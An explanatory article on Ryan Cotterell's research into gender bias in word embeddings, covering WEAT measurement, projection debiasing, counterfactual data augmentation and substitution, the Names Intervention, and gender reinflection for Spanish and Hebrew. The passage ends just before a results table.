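# Ryan Cotterell's work on gender bias and counterfactual data augmentation

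## How gender bias in word embeddings was found and first treated

Ryan Cotterell is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In 2019 he and his co-authors published two methods for reducing gender bias in language technology by editing the text that a system learns from. One swaps first names along with gendered words in English. The other changes the gender of whole sentences in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, where adjectives or verbs must agree with the noun. His later research includes methods for erasing a concept, such as gender, from the internal representations of language models.

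Cotterell worked at the University of Cambridge when the 2019 papers appeared and later at ETH Zurich, where an undated RegHorizon biography, *Prof. Ryan Cotterell*, lists him as a tenure-track assistant professor. He wrote *It's All in the Name* (2019), which introduced the English method, with Rowan Hall Maudslay and Simone Teufel, also at Cambridge, and Hila Gonen of Bar-Ilan University in Israel. He wrote the paper on inflected languages with Ran Zmigrod, Sabrina Mielke and Hanna Wallach. He then wrote a 2020 paper with Francisco Vargas of Cambridge, and worked on erasure with Shauli Ravfogel and Yoav Goldberg. Goldberg and Gonen had earlier written the critique that the English method was meant to answer.

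### Word embeddings and the stereotypes in them

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. An algorithm learns these numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, by tracking which other words appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to x".

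The same arithmetic also produces stereotyped analogies. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied a widely used embedding, trained on Google News text, that represents each word as 300 numbers. They found that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

They then generated 150 analogies to the pair "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

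Word embeddings draw on all the contexts in which a word occurs, and they place "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male". Counting only adjacent words would suggest the opposite, because "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers presumably mention the gender they find surprising.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned such observations into a standard measurement, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It takes two equal-sized sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (mathematics words and arts words, say), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (male terms and female terms). The association of a single word $w$ is its average similarity to the male terms minus its average similarity to the female ones:

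$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b).$$

The effect size $d$ compares the two target sets and divides by the spread across all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

A $d$ of 0 means no difference, and the maximum is 2. In an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and her co-authors found a $d$ of 1.06 for mathematics against arts, 1.24 for science against arts, and 1.81 for the link between male names and careers and between female names and family. In the later *Science* version of the paper, they cite a convention that a $d$ of 0.8 or more is large.

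These $d$ values don't mean what they would in a psychology experiment, because the "subjects" are words, eight to a set in the gender tests. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also warns readers that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT is more reliable for before-and-after comparisons on fixed word lists, which is how the later debiasing papers mostly use it. Some of the associations it measures also reflect real conditions. The gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those occupations in the United States. An embedding that accurately records an unequal labour market can still do damage in, for example, a tool that ranks job applicants.

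### Removing a gender direction

Bolukbasi and his co-authors also proposed a way to remove the bias, called the projection method here and WED (word embedding debiasing) in Hall Maudslay's paper. It starts from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, among them "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John". The difference between the two vectors varies from pair to pair, partly because words have other uses ("man the station"), so the method finds the direction that these differences have most in common.

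To find it, take the two vectors $\vec a_i$ and $\vec b_i$ of each pair, compute their average, and subtract that average from both. This strips out whatever the two words share and leaves the contrast between them: half of the difference $\vec \delta_i = \vec a_i - \vec b_i$, with a plus sign for one word and a minus sign for the other. Then combine the contrasts of all $N$ pairs in a covariance matrix, which for sets of two words comes down to

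$$C = \frac{1}{4}\left(\vec\delta_1\vec\delta_1^{\top} + \dots + \vec\delta_N\vec\delta_N^{\top}\right).$$

The eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction along which the pairs vary most, and the method scales this vector to length 1 and uses it as the gender direction $g$. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only this eigenvector, though one could keep several and work with a plane or a larger subspace. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in their embedding. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the procedure on their own embeddings, it accounted for only a little over 40%. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named the underlying assumption the linear subspace hypothesis and tested it.

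Next comes "neutralise". Every word that is not gendered by definition loses its component along $g$, and what remains goes back to length 1:

$$\vec w \leftarrow \frac{\vec w - (\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec w - (\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, so $g = (1, 0)$, and "she" is $(0.8, 0.6)$, "he" is $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and "nurse" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The similarity of "nurse" to "she" is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$, and to "he" it is 0. Neutralising "nurse" sets its gender coordinate to 0, which leaves $(0, 0.8)$, and this rescales to $(0, 1)$. The similarity of "nurse" to each pronoun is then 0.6.

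That worked out evenly because "she" and "he" had the same second coordinate. Real pairs seldom match so well, hence the last step, "equalise". Suppose "grandmother" is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "grandfather" is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A neutralised "babysit" at $(0, 1)$ would still be closer to the grandmother, 0.8 against 0.6. Equalising gives both words the average of their non-gender parts, 0.7, and places them at equal distances on either side of the gender axis: $(0.71, 0.7)$ and $(-0.71, 0.7)$. In general, with $\mu$ the mean of the pair, a subscript $B$ for the part of a vector along $g$, and $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$,

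$$\vec w \leftarrow \nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;\frac{\vec w_B-\mu_B}{\lVert \vec w_B-\mu_B\rVert}.$$

Hall Maudslay and his co-authors, who found the original equations hard to follow, wrote out proofs that the new vectors have length 1 and that the two words in each pair end up equally far from any given neutral word.

The method did well by its own measures. The share of analogies that most raters found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to x" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed. One drawback of equalising is that the treated vectors no longer reflect that English has the phrase "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother a regulation".

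### What remained after projection

Neutralising deals with direct bias, an association between an explicitly gendered word and another word, such as "man" with "programmer". Bolukbasi and his co-authors also described indirect bias, an association between two words that are not explicitly gendered, which arises because both are associated with the same gender. Their example was "receptionist", which lay much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured how much of a similarity came from gender by removing the component along $g$ from both words and calculating how far the similarity dropped, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". This measure cannot reveal a failure of the projection method, because once two words have no component along $g$, their score is zero by construction.

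Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for bias instead in the distances among the supposedly neutral words. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the untreated embedding, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a clustering algorithm to sort their treated vectors into two groups without the labels. The groups matched the original male and female labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment and about 50% expected from random sorting. They also trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. It was right 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% before treatment.

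They explain that removing one direction out of 300 leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A second technique, which confines gender to a single coordinate during training, did no better on the classifier test (the classifier was 96.53% accurate).

The clustering result probably overstates the stereotyping. Among the most male-leaning words were "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", which are common in sports reporting and would cluster even in an embedding with no gender bias. Bolukbasi and his co-authors had made the same point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for good reason. The clusters are still a practical concern, because a program that screens résumés without seeing the applicant's gender can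 learn to prefer men from words associated with men, and it hardly matters whether those words cluster because of topic or stereotype.

### Editing the text instead

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, had meanwhile taken a different route and left the vectors alone. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), makes a copy of the training text, switches the gendered words in the copy, and trains on the original and the copy together. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" gains a twin, "the man cleaned the kitchen", and cleaning no longer goes with one gender more than the other. Formally, if the data are pairs of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the new training set is

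$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}.$$

The answer $y$ stays the same, so the system learns that gender should make no difference to it.

The simplest version takes a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress", and replaces every occurrence of each word with its partner. According to Hall Maudslay's paper, the list has 124 pairs. A "grammar" version leaves a gendered word alone when the word refers to someone with a proper name, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become King Elizabeth. It also uses part-of-speech labels to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

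Lu and his co-authors compared CDA with projection on coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person, and language modelling, which means predicting the next word. They measured bias by giving each system pairs of sentences, such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she", and averaging the size of the gap in scores over a list of occupations. Coreference accuracy is an F1 score, where higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

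| System | Treatment | Occupation bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, fixed embeddings | None | 3.00 | F1 67.20 |
| | Projection | 2.03 | F1 67.10 |
| | CDA (grammar) | 1.03 | F1 67.40 |
| | Both | 0.51 | F1 67.10 |
| Coreference, embeddings that keep learning | None | 2.95 | F1 69.10 |
| | Projection before training | 2.50 | F1 68.82 |
| | Projection after training | 0.90 | F1 66.04 |
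| | CDA (grammar) | 0.93 | F1 69.02 |
| Language model | None | 0.054 | Perplexity 83.39 |
| | Projection after training | 0.015 | Perplexity 1128.15 |
| | CDA (grammar) | 0.029 | Perplexity 84.03 |
| | CDA (simple) | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.63 |

Projection worked poorly when the embeddings were trained along with the rest of the system. Applying it before training did little, because training reintroduced the bias. Applying it afterwards changed vectors that other layers had adapted to, which made the language model useless. CDA avoided both problems. The comparison somewhat favors CDA, though, because the test sentences differ by the same pronoun swap that CDA uses in training. Lu and colleagues themselves expected the simple version to bring the measured bias close to zero for this reason. The test also covers only direct bias, so it could not have detected the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg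 found a year later.

Projection assumes that gender lies along a particular direction in the embedding space, so it misses anything outside that direction. CDA makes no such assumption because it trains new vectors on balanced text, which is why Hall Maudslay, Cotterell and their co-authors preferred it. But CDA, like projection, needs lists of words assumed to carry gender, and a list can be wrong about usage. For example, swapping "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word, which it largely no longer is. Swapping words from a list also ignores context. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives the example of a biography in which a dictionary swap turned a Bachelor of Science into a "Spinster of Science".

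CDA also takes more computation than projection, which works on a finished embedding. CDA requires training on an augmented corpus, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes is roughly twice the size of the original. The survey nonetheless found CDA in wide use because it is so simple to implement, and new variants have continued to appear, including the one in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

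The grammar version leaves unchanged every "he" or "she" that refers to a named person, along with whatever the text associates with that person. This is a further weakness, and a large one for news and encyclopedia text, much of which is about named people. Hall Maudslay and his co-authors addressed it with the Names Intervention, which swaps the names too.

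## Swapping names as well as gendered words in English text

Hall Maudslay and colleagues started from a flaw in the grammar version of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). When a text reads "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", the grammar version leaves "he" unchanged but still adds a copy of the text to the training corpus. The corpus then links "he" with "executive" twice instead of once, so the treatment could strengthen the bias it is meant to remove.

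The link grows only in absolute terms. Suppose that, in sentences about named people, "executive" appears with "he" ten times and with "she" twice. Duplication raises the counts to 20 and 4, but the ratio is still five to one. Embedding algorithms respond largely to relative frequencies, so the more likely harm is that this part of the bias remains. The paper proposed two changes, one that avoids the duplication and one that swaps the names.

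### Substituting instead of duplicating

For each document, counterfactual data substitution (CDS) switches all the gendered words with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the text unchanged. The corpus keeps its original length, and "he" and "she" then appear in similar contexts on average. CDS makes one choice for the whole document because choosing separately for each sentence could change a character's gender partway through a story.

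Duplicated text has peculiar statistics. Every word that the swap does not touch occurs exactly twice as often as before, so nearly all word counts are even and almost no word occurs just once. The vocabulary is also too small for the length of the text. By Heaps' law, an empirical regularity, the number of distinct words $V$ grows with text length $n$ roughly as

$$V = K n^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is often near 0.5 for English. At that value, a natural corpus of twice the length would contain about 41% more distinct words, while a duplicated one contains hardly any more.

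Hall Maudslay and his co-authors could not predict what this does to an embedding, but thought it safer to avoid. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* points out that they never proved this assumption. In their own experiments, CDS had lower direct bias than the matching form of CDA in 80% of comparisons, excluding one test that could not distinguish the two methods, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The practical advantages of CDS are clearer, because training time for Word2Vec, the embedding algorithm they used, grows in proportion to the length of the corpus. Each further kind of swap would also double the corpus again under CDA, but would add nothing under CDS.

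### Pairing the names

The Names Intervention pairs each first name on its list with a fixed name of the other gender and swaps the two wherever they occur. "Tom" becomes a woman's name, "he" becomes "she", and the sentence stays grammatical without software to work out whom "he" refers to.

The names come from the United States Social Security Administration, which publishes the first names and genders on card applications for people born after 1879. Paired names should be similar in how common they are and how strongly they are associated with one gender. If "John" were paired with "Taylor", which both men and women use, every male Taylor would become a John, leaving a male name among pronouns that had been changed to female. If the very common "James" were paired with the rare "Sybil", then "Sybil" would behave like a male name in the swapped text, because it would appear far more often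 in contexts written about men than in those written about women.

The method therefore treats each name as a point with two coordinates: how many people of its main gender have the name, and how many of its other gender. It takes the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender and looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total distance between partners:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{2500} \lVert m_i - f_{\pi(i)} \rVert,$$

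where $m_i$ is the point for a male name and $f_{\pi(i)}$ the point for its female partner.

In an example with invented counts, two male names are at (100, 1) and (10, 6), and two female names are at (90, 2) and (12, 5). Pairing the common names with each other gives a distance of $\sqrt{10^2+1^2} \approx 10.0$, and pairing the two rarer, more ambiguous names gives $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.2$, for a total of about 12. The opposite pairing gives $\sqrt{88^2+4^2} \approx 88.1$ and $\sqrt{80^2+4^2} \approx 80.1$, for a total of about 168. Both options can be checked by hand here, but for 2,500 names on each side the authors used the Hungarian method, a 1955 algorithm that finds the best pairing without trying them all.

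Some names, such as "Rose", "Amber" and "Mark", are also ordinary words. Named-entity recognition, software that labels the names in a text, determines which occurrences to swap.

### Results on news text and Wikipedia

Hall Maudslay and his co-authors compared eight treatments with an untreated control on two corpora, the Annotated English Gigaword (news text) and Wikipedia. Each treatment produced an embedding with 300 numbers per word. Three treatments used projection, which removes a gender direction from word vectors after training. One of these removed a single direction, another removed a two-dimensional subspace that accounted for over 70% of the variation among gendered pairs, and the third also used the 5,000 paired names.

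They measured direct bias with the WEAT effect size $d$. Negative values mean that the stereotype has reversed.

| Treatment | Gigaword: maths vs arts | Gigaword: science vs arts | Wikipedia: maths vs arts | Wikipedia: science vs arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA (simple) | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA (grammar) | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDS (grammar) | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
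| CDA with names | -0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| CDS with names | -0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Projection, one direction | -0.73 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Projection, two dimensions | -0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Projection, two dimensions, with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | -0.46 | -0.42 |

The grammar version of CDA, which doesn't swap gendered words that refer to named people, barely lowered the scores, as the Tom example suggests. Swapping names helped a good deal on Gigaword and much less on Wikipedia. Overall, projection did slightly better than text editing on direct bias. Projection with names also scored lowest on a third test, careers against family, at 0.59 on Gigaword and 0.85 on Wikipedia. That test represents gender by first names such as "John" and "Amy", whose vectors this treatment adjusts directly.

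Indirect bias was harder to remove. The authors adapted two tests from Gonen and Goldberg to measure it. In the first, they took the 1,000 words with the strongest male or female bias before treatment, reduced their treated vectors to two dimensions and clustered them. They measured cluster purity with the V-measure, which is 1 when the clusters match the original genders exactly and 0 when they carry no information about them. CDS with names lowered the score by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609, an average reduction of 49%. Treatments without name swapping lowered it far less.

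Those percentages make the improvement sound larger than it is, because the V-measure drops steeply after the first few errors. If the errors fall evenly on two equal groups, a score of 0.420 still means that about 86% of the words are grouped with others of their original gender, and 0.609 means about 92%. In the second test, a classifier could still recover the original gender of 88.9% of the test words on Wikipedia after CDS with names. This was significantly lower than for any other treatment, but far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The authors fairly describe the method as a "partial solution". They also did not think the clustering should fall to zero, since "engineer" and "car" may belong together for reasons that have little to do with gender.

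Adding names made the list of gendered words much longer, but the extra length alone does not explain why the names helped. Projection with the same 5,000 names, included to test this explanation, reduced cluster purity by only 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia. This is probably because projection uses the extra pairs only to reposition the names themselves. Retraining on swapped text changes the vector of every word that used to appear near those names.

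Projection also damaged gender information that an embedding ought to keep. In a test of 506 legitimate analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the untreated Gigaword embedding got 9.3% wrong and the best projection variant 27.1%. On Wikipedia the figures were 8.7% and 18.8%. Embeddings trained with CDA or CDS made fewer errors than the untreated ones, though on Wikipedia the improvement was not always significant. Swapping a whole document keeps "nephew" near words like "he" and "uncle", so the embedding still distinguishes it from "niece".

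Neither approach harmed general quality much. The correlation with human judgements of word similarity on Gigaword was 0.385 without treatment, 0.380 for CDS with names and 0.395 for two-dimensional projection. Differences in classifying film reviews as positive or negative were also small.

### Problems with lists and names

All the treatments depend on fixed word lists, which the researchers considered a fundamental limitation. The lists miss spelling variants such as "mum" and "mom". Some words have more than one counterpart ("his" corresponds to both "her" and "hers"), while others, like "uterus" and "breastfeed", have none. Because pairing allows for only two genders, it also leaves out non-binary people. The names are American, exclude most nicknames and have to be equal in number for men and women.

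*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* reports errors from running the method on online biographies. The word list lacked "himself" and "herself", so "Laura", who was "teaching herself some Python", became "Anthony", who was still "teaching herself". Elsewhere the method changed "he" to "she" but left "Mark" unchanged, and it turned the book title *King Bob's New Clothes* into *Queen Lula's New Clothes*.

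Even so, the swap reduced bias in a classifier that the same researchers trained to tell whether a biography belonged to a male-dominated or a female-dominated occupation. The difference between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions fell from 0.105 to 0.065 when they swapped only gendered words and to 0.045 when they swapped names too. They had sampled the data to exaggerate its bias, so the reduction on ordinary biographies could be smaller.

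A swap can also make a true statement false, for instance by turning a historical man into a woman. For this reason, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) drew mainly on fiction to build *Counter-GAP*, a test of coreference resolution. A name also conveys more than gender, so a system may change its answer merely because the name is different. To account for this, they compared swaps between two names of the same gender with swaps across genders. All four language models they tested were significantly less consistent across genders, so the change of name alone did not explain the effect. In the same test, CDA that swapped names reduced the bias more than CDA that replaced them with anonymous markers.

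A more basic objection is that names are poor evidence of gender. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) cite the Names Intervention among many uses of names in language research that they think need more care. "Andrea" and "Nicola" are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, and many Chinese names lose any gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. Gautam and colleagues cite a study in which tools that infer gender or race from names had overall error rates between 4.6% and 86%. For non-binary people, the error rate of gender classifiers is almost always 100%.

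This objection is strongest against software that assigns a gender to real individuals. The Names Intervention depends only on which names writers and readers usually treat as male or female. Gautam and colleagues accept that names can be better evidence of how others perceive someone than of who that person is, and *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) defends a similarly narrow use. But a list of American names will not capture even perceived gender in text about people from other countries.

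Researchers who test hiring software have since used other name lists. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) submitted the same résumés to language models under twelve male and twelve female Japanese names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 American first names that signal both race and gender. Hall Maudslay and his co-authors had suggested extending their method to race. These two studies, however, swap names to detect bias and do not retrain a model on the swapped text.

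### Do the gains reach real tasks?

Cotterell also worked on gender bias in ELMo, an early language model. Unlike Word2Vec, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, ELMo computes a new vector for the word in each sentence. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that male pronouns were over three times as common as female ones in ELMo's training text. They then tested an ELMo-based coreference system on sentences where only the meaning shows whom a pronoun refers to. It scored 79.1 when the pronoun fitted the occupational stereotype and 49.5 when it did not.

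Training the coreference system on both the original and gender-swapped text cut the gap between its scores on stereotyped sentences and the others to 1.0. Its score fell to 65.9 on stereotyped sentences and rose to 64.9 on the others, while its score on a standard coreference test fell from 72.7 to 71.0. Another method, which takes less computation, averaged ELMo's vectors for a sentence and its gender-swapped version at test time. Even combined with debiased word embeddings, this method left a gap of 11.1.

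Zhao and her co-authors had swapped words in the training data for the task. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) also tested swaps in the general text on which a language model learns. It used BERT and ALBERT, two widely used language models of that period, to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments. Using CDA only on the general text did not consistently make either task fairer. Swapping gendered words and names in the task data, with the names method of Hall Maudslay and his co-authors, narrowed the gap between men and women in correct predictions, and doing both narrowed it most.

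CDA remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026). But retraining an existing language model with it can make the model worse at language modelling. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, plain CDA reduced how often the older model GPT-2 preferred a stereotyped sentence from 63.17% to 57.34%, where 50% is neutral. GPT-2 also preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one less often, down from 77.46% to 69.61%. For BERT, the bias score fell only from 59.95% to 58.55%, while the second measure fell from 79.87% to 68.41%. Having a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences with more context recovered most of this loss. The researchers also tested a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, but only on bias and language-modelling benchmarks, not on practical tasks.

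Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al. (2025) did test such tasks in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, using Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal records written out as text. Their CDA duplicated each training record with the gender reversed and adjusted related details to match. When they trained the language models themselves to make the predictions, CDA significantly improved only one of three fairness measures, equalised odds, which compares error rates between men and women ($p = 0.008$). The improvement in demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, fell just short of significance ($p = 0.062$).

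Results also varied by model. On the income task, the equalised-odds gap for Phi-3 fell from 0.399 to 0.305, while for Gemma-2 it stayed at 0.315. All three measures improved significantly when the researchers first retrained the models to give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers similar probabilities and then applied CDA to the task data. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the far more capable models of 2026.

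Many people now adapt a language model just by writing instructions, so there is no task training data in which to swap words. Bias in the underlying model may then matter more. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral associated 40 occupations with men or women, before and after prompting them to do coreference resolution. The two sets of measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher, whereas most earlier studies of retrained models had found little connection. None of the prompts they wrote to reduce bias worked consistently. They did not test CDA, so it is still unknown whether swapping genders in a model's original training text would make its prompted answers fairer.

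## Changing the gender of a sentence in Spanish, Hebrew and other inflected languages

Swapping words from a list works in English because English articles, adjectives and verbs stay the same whatever a person's gender. In Spanish, all three words of "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) change when the engineer is a woman, giving "la ingeniera experta". Swapping only "ingeniero" for "ingeniera" would produce the ungrammatical "el ingeniera experto", and a language model trained on such text would learn the mistake.

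*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) extended counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) to inflected languages. The method changes the gender of a noun that refers to a person, then changes the words that have to agree with it. Which words have to agree depends on the language. For example, verbs have masculine and feminine forms in Hebrew but not in Spanish.

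Changing every gendered word in the sentence would not work either. In the slides for their conference talk, Zmigrod and colleagues give the German sentence "Der Arzt sitzt auf einem Stuhl" (the male doctor sits on a chair). To make the doctor female, "der Arzt" has to become "die Ärztin", but "einem" must not change, because it agrees with "Stuhl", which is masculine regardless of the doctor's gender.

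### Four steps

The method turns "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) into its feminine counterpart as follows.

1. Analyse the sentence. Software finds the grammatical links between words, the dictionary form of each word, and its tags. "Ingeniero" is a noun with the tags masculine and singular.
2. Intervene on the noun, by changing its tag from masculine to feminine.
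3. Infer the other tags. "El", "alemán" and "experto" should become feminine, while "es" and "muy" should stay the same.
4. Reinflect. A second model takes each dictionary form with its new tags and produces the right word, so "experto" with the tags feminine and singular becomes "experta".

The result is "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". The fourth step was already fairly reliable, with the inflection model right 97.8% of the time in Spanish and 95.2% in Hebrew. The third step was new, and nobody had collected pairs of masculine and feminine sentences that could teach a system to do it. The researchers therefore trained their model on ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations, 14,187 in Spanish and 5,241 in Hebrew, so that it could learn which words usually agree.

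### How the model infers agreement

The model is a Markov random field, which scores a whole combination of values by multiplying scores for small parts of it. Here the values are the words' tags, and the parts come from the dependency tree, a diagram of the grammatical links in a sentence. Each link $i \to j$ means that word $i$ depends on word $j$ in some relation, such as "adjective modifying a noun". If $\mathbf m$ is a sequence of tags for the whole sentence, its probability, given the tree and the parts of speech, is

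$$P(\mathbf m) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i \to j} \psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j)\;\phi_i(m_i),$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the same product over all possible tag sequences, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The pairwise factor $\psi$ measures how well the tags of two linked words fit together. In the simpler of two versions, each tag becomes a vector $\bar m$ of ones and zeros that records which properties it has (masculine, feminine, singular and so on). A matrix of learned weights $W$, one for each combination of two parts of speech and a relation, then gives

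$$\psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j) = \exp\left(\bar m_i^{\top}\, W\, \bar m_j\right).$$

The factor depends only on grammar, not the words themselves, so what the model learns about one adjective and its noun applies to every such pair. A second version used a small neural network to share information between combinations, but it performed no better.

The unary factor $\phi$ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals 1 if a word's tag changes and $\alpha$, a number greater than 1, if the word keeps its original tag. With a very large $\alpha$, only the noun would change. Zmigrod and colleagues tried several values and chose $\log\alpha = 1$, or $\alpha \approx 2.7$.

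As an example with invented scores, suppose the noun is now feminine and $\psi$ is 20 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 1 when it does not. Making the adjective feminine scores $20 \times 1 = 20$, and leaving it masculine scores $1 \times 2.7 = 2.7$, so the model changes it, with a probability of about 88%. Where gender agreement hardly matters, $\psi$ might be 1.5 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Changing the word then scores 1.5 and leaving it scores 2.7, so the model leaves it unchanged.

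The method struggles with conjunctions. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), both nouns describe one person, so both should change. But nouns joined by "and" often refer to different people, so the model learns only a weak preference for matching their genders. It may change "ingeniero" to "ingeniera" and leave "escritor" masculine.

Information about which nouns refer to the same person would help, but it would link words that the tree already connects, creating loops, and the method relies on the tree having none. To find the best tags, the method uses belief propagation, which starts at the outermost words of the tree and works inward. For each tag the next word could have, it records the best score available from the branch it has just covered. At the root, it picks the best total and traces the choices back outward.

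In a tree, only one path joins any two words, so branches affect each other only through the word where they meet. Belief propagation can therefore compute an exact answer with little computation. A sentence of 37 words with two possible tags each has $2^{37}$ combinations, about 137 billion, but the work in belief propagation is proportional to the number of words times the square of the number of tags, which here is $37 \times 2^2 = 148$.

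### Accuracy in Spanish and Hebrew

To test the method, native speakers changed the gender of a noun by hand in 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences and corrected the rest of each sentence to match. The researchers compared their model with hand-written rules that make articles and adjectives agree with nouns in Spanish, and adjectives and verbs agree with nouns in Hebrew. Precision is the share of a method's changes that were right, recall is the share of the necessary changes it made, and F1 combines the two. The scores exclude the noun itself.

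| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, learned model | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, learned model | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

The learned model found many more of the necessary changes than the rules did, with slightly lower precision. The figures for correct word forms are inflated because most words did not need to change. Precision, recall and overall tag accuracy together imply that only about a fifth of the tags needed to change, so a method that changed nothing would have got about 80% of them right. Recall is more informative. The model missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and over a third in Hebrew, and each missed change leaves a word that no longer agrees.

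### The effect on language models

Zmigrod and colleagues then tested whether the new sentences reduced stereotyping in language models. They took a million Wikipedia sentences each in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Whenever a sentence contained a noun for a person, they added a version with the other gender, and if it contained several, they added every combination. These nouns appeared in 20% of the Spanish and Hebrew sentences but only 7% of the French ones. Some additions were mistakes. For example, "alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

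For each language they trained one model on the original text, one on text with simple word swaps, and one on text from their own method. They measured stereotyping as the logarithm of how much likelier a model is to begin a sentence with a masculine phrase than with its feminine counterpart:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{El ingeniero bueno} \dots)}{P(\text{La ingeniera buena} \dots)}.$$

Zero means the two are equally likely. A similar ratio, between correct phrases and incorrect ones such as "el ingeniera bueno", measures grammaticality. The table gives the log-likelihoods for "the good engineer" and the resulting scores.

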